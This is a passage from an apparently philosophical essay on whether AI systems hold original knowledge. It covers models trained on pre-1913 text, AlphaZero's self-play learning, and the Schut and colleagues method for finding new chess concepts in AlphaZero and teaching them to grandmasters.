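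Daniel Göttlich and colleagues have trained models of this kind, called Ranke-4B, each on text from before a cutoff date, the earliest being 1913. They built the models mainly to study how people of the time wrote and thought, not to test whether a model can make discoveries. Such a test would need careful controls, because a scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a tester who already knows the answer can give it away through the questions they ask.

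The matrix result has already passed a simpler version of the test. The model could not have got its proof that the exponent is 9/4 from earlier text, because nobody had one and most experts expected a different number. But the test measures whether the knowledge is new, not whether the meaning is. A model trained on text up to 1911 that wrote down Einstein's equations would still have learned "mass" and "gravity" from people who used those words before 1911.

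### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned from no human text or games. It started with the rules and improved by playing against itself until it was stronger than any person. Its neural network judges positions and suggests moves, and a search program explores where those moves might lead. The older program AlphaGo is a less clear case because it first learned from human games. Its 37th move in one game of Go astonished its opponent, Lee Sedol.

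Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that is useful for some task and leaves out whatever is irrelevant to it. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a vector in the network that goes with a certain kind of position or plan. Among the vectors that fit, take the one with the smallest sum |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, which tends to set most of the entries to zero.
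2. Keep the vector only if another AI system that lacks the concept can learn it and then do better at a related task.
3. Compare the network's vectors for AlphaZero's games with its vectors for human games, and keep only concepts that contain something missing from the human ones.
4. Find positions that illustrate each remaining concept and give them to strong players as puzzles.

In one of these positions, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its own first row to regroup its pieces on the other side.

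Four top grandmasters tried to solve such puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then found its moves more often when they tried again. Schut and colleagues add that the players' comments showed they understood and appreciated the plans, which often combined familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. This is encouraging evidence that people can learn from the program, but the group was very small, and practice with this type of puzzle may explain some of the improvement.

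The third step is also weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem, because it shows only that a concept is missing from a collection of human games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Some player may have had the idea but never used it in those games.

The improvement also does not show that the grandmasters learned the same concept as AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues taught them with examples, without needing a word for each idea. A grandmaster might think "bring the pieces round to the queen's side" and choose the same moves as the program, even if the program's vector stands for something slightly different. Kondylidis and colleagues found the same problem with programs that coordinated perfectly but used their signals differently.

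AlphaZero trained without human games, so its states, like those of the Othello network trained on random games, cannot have inherited content from human sentences or from the plans of human players. People supplied the rules and the goal of winning, but nobody rated its moves, and the result of each game determined what training preserved. If training can give a state content, a state that helps AlphaZero win may be about a feature of the chess position, regardless of what any person thought about that feature.

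For this argument, it does not matter whether the idea is new to people. Schut and colleagues mention earlier work that found familiar human chess concepts in AlphaZero too. The program learned those concepts from its own games, so there is as much reason to think they have original content as there is for the plan that surprised the grandmasters.
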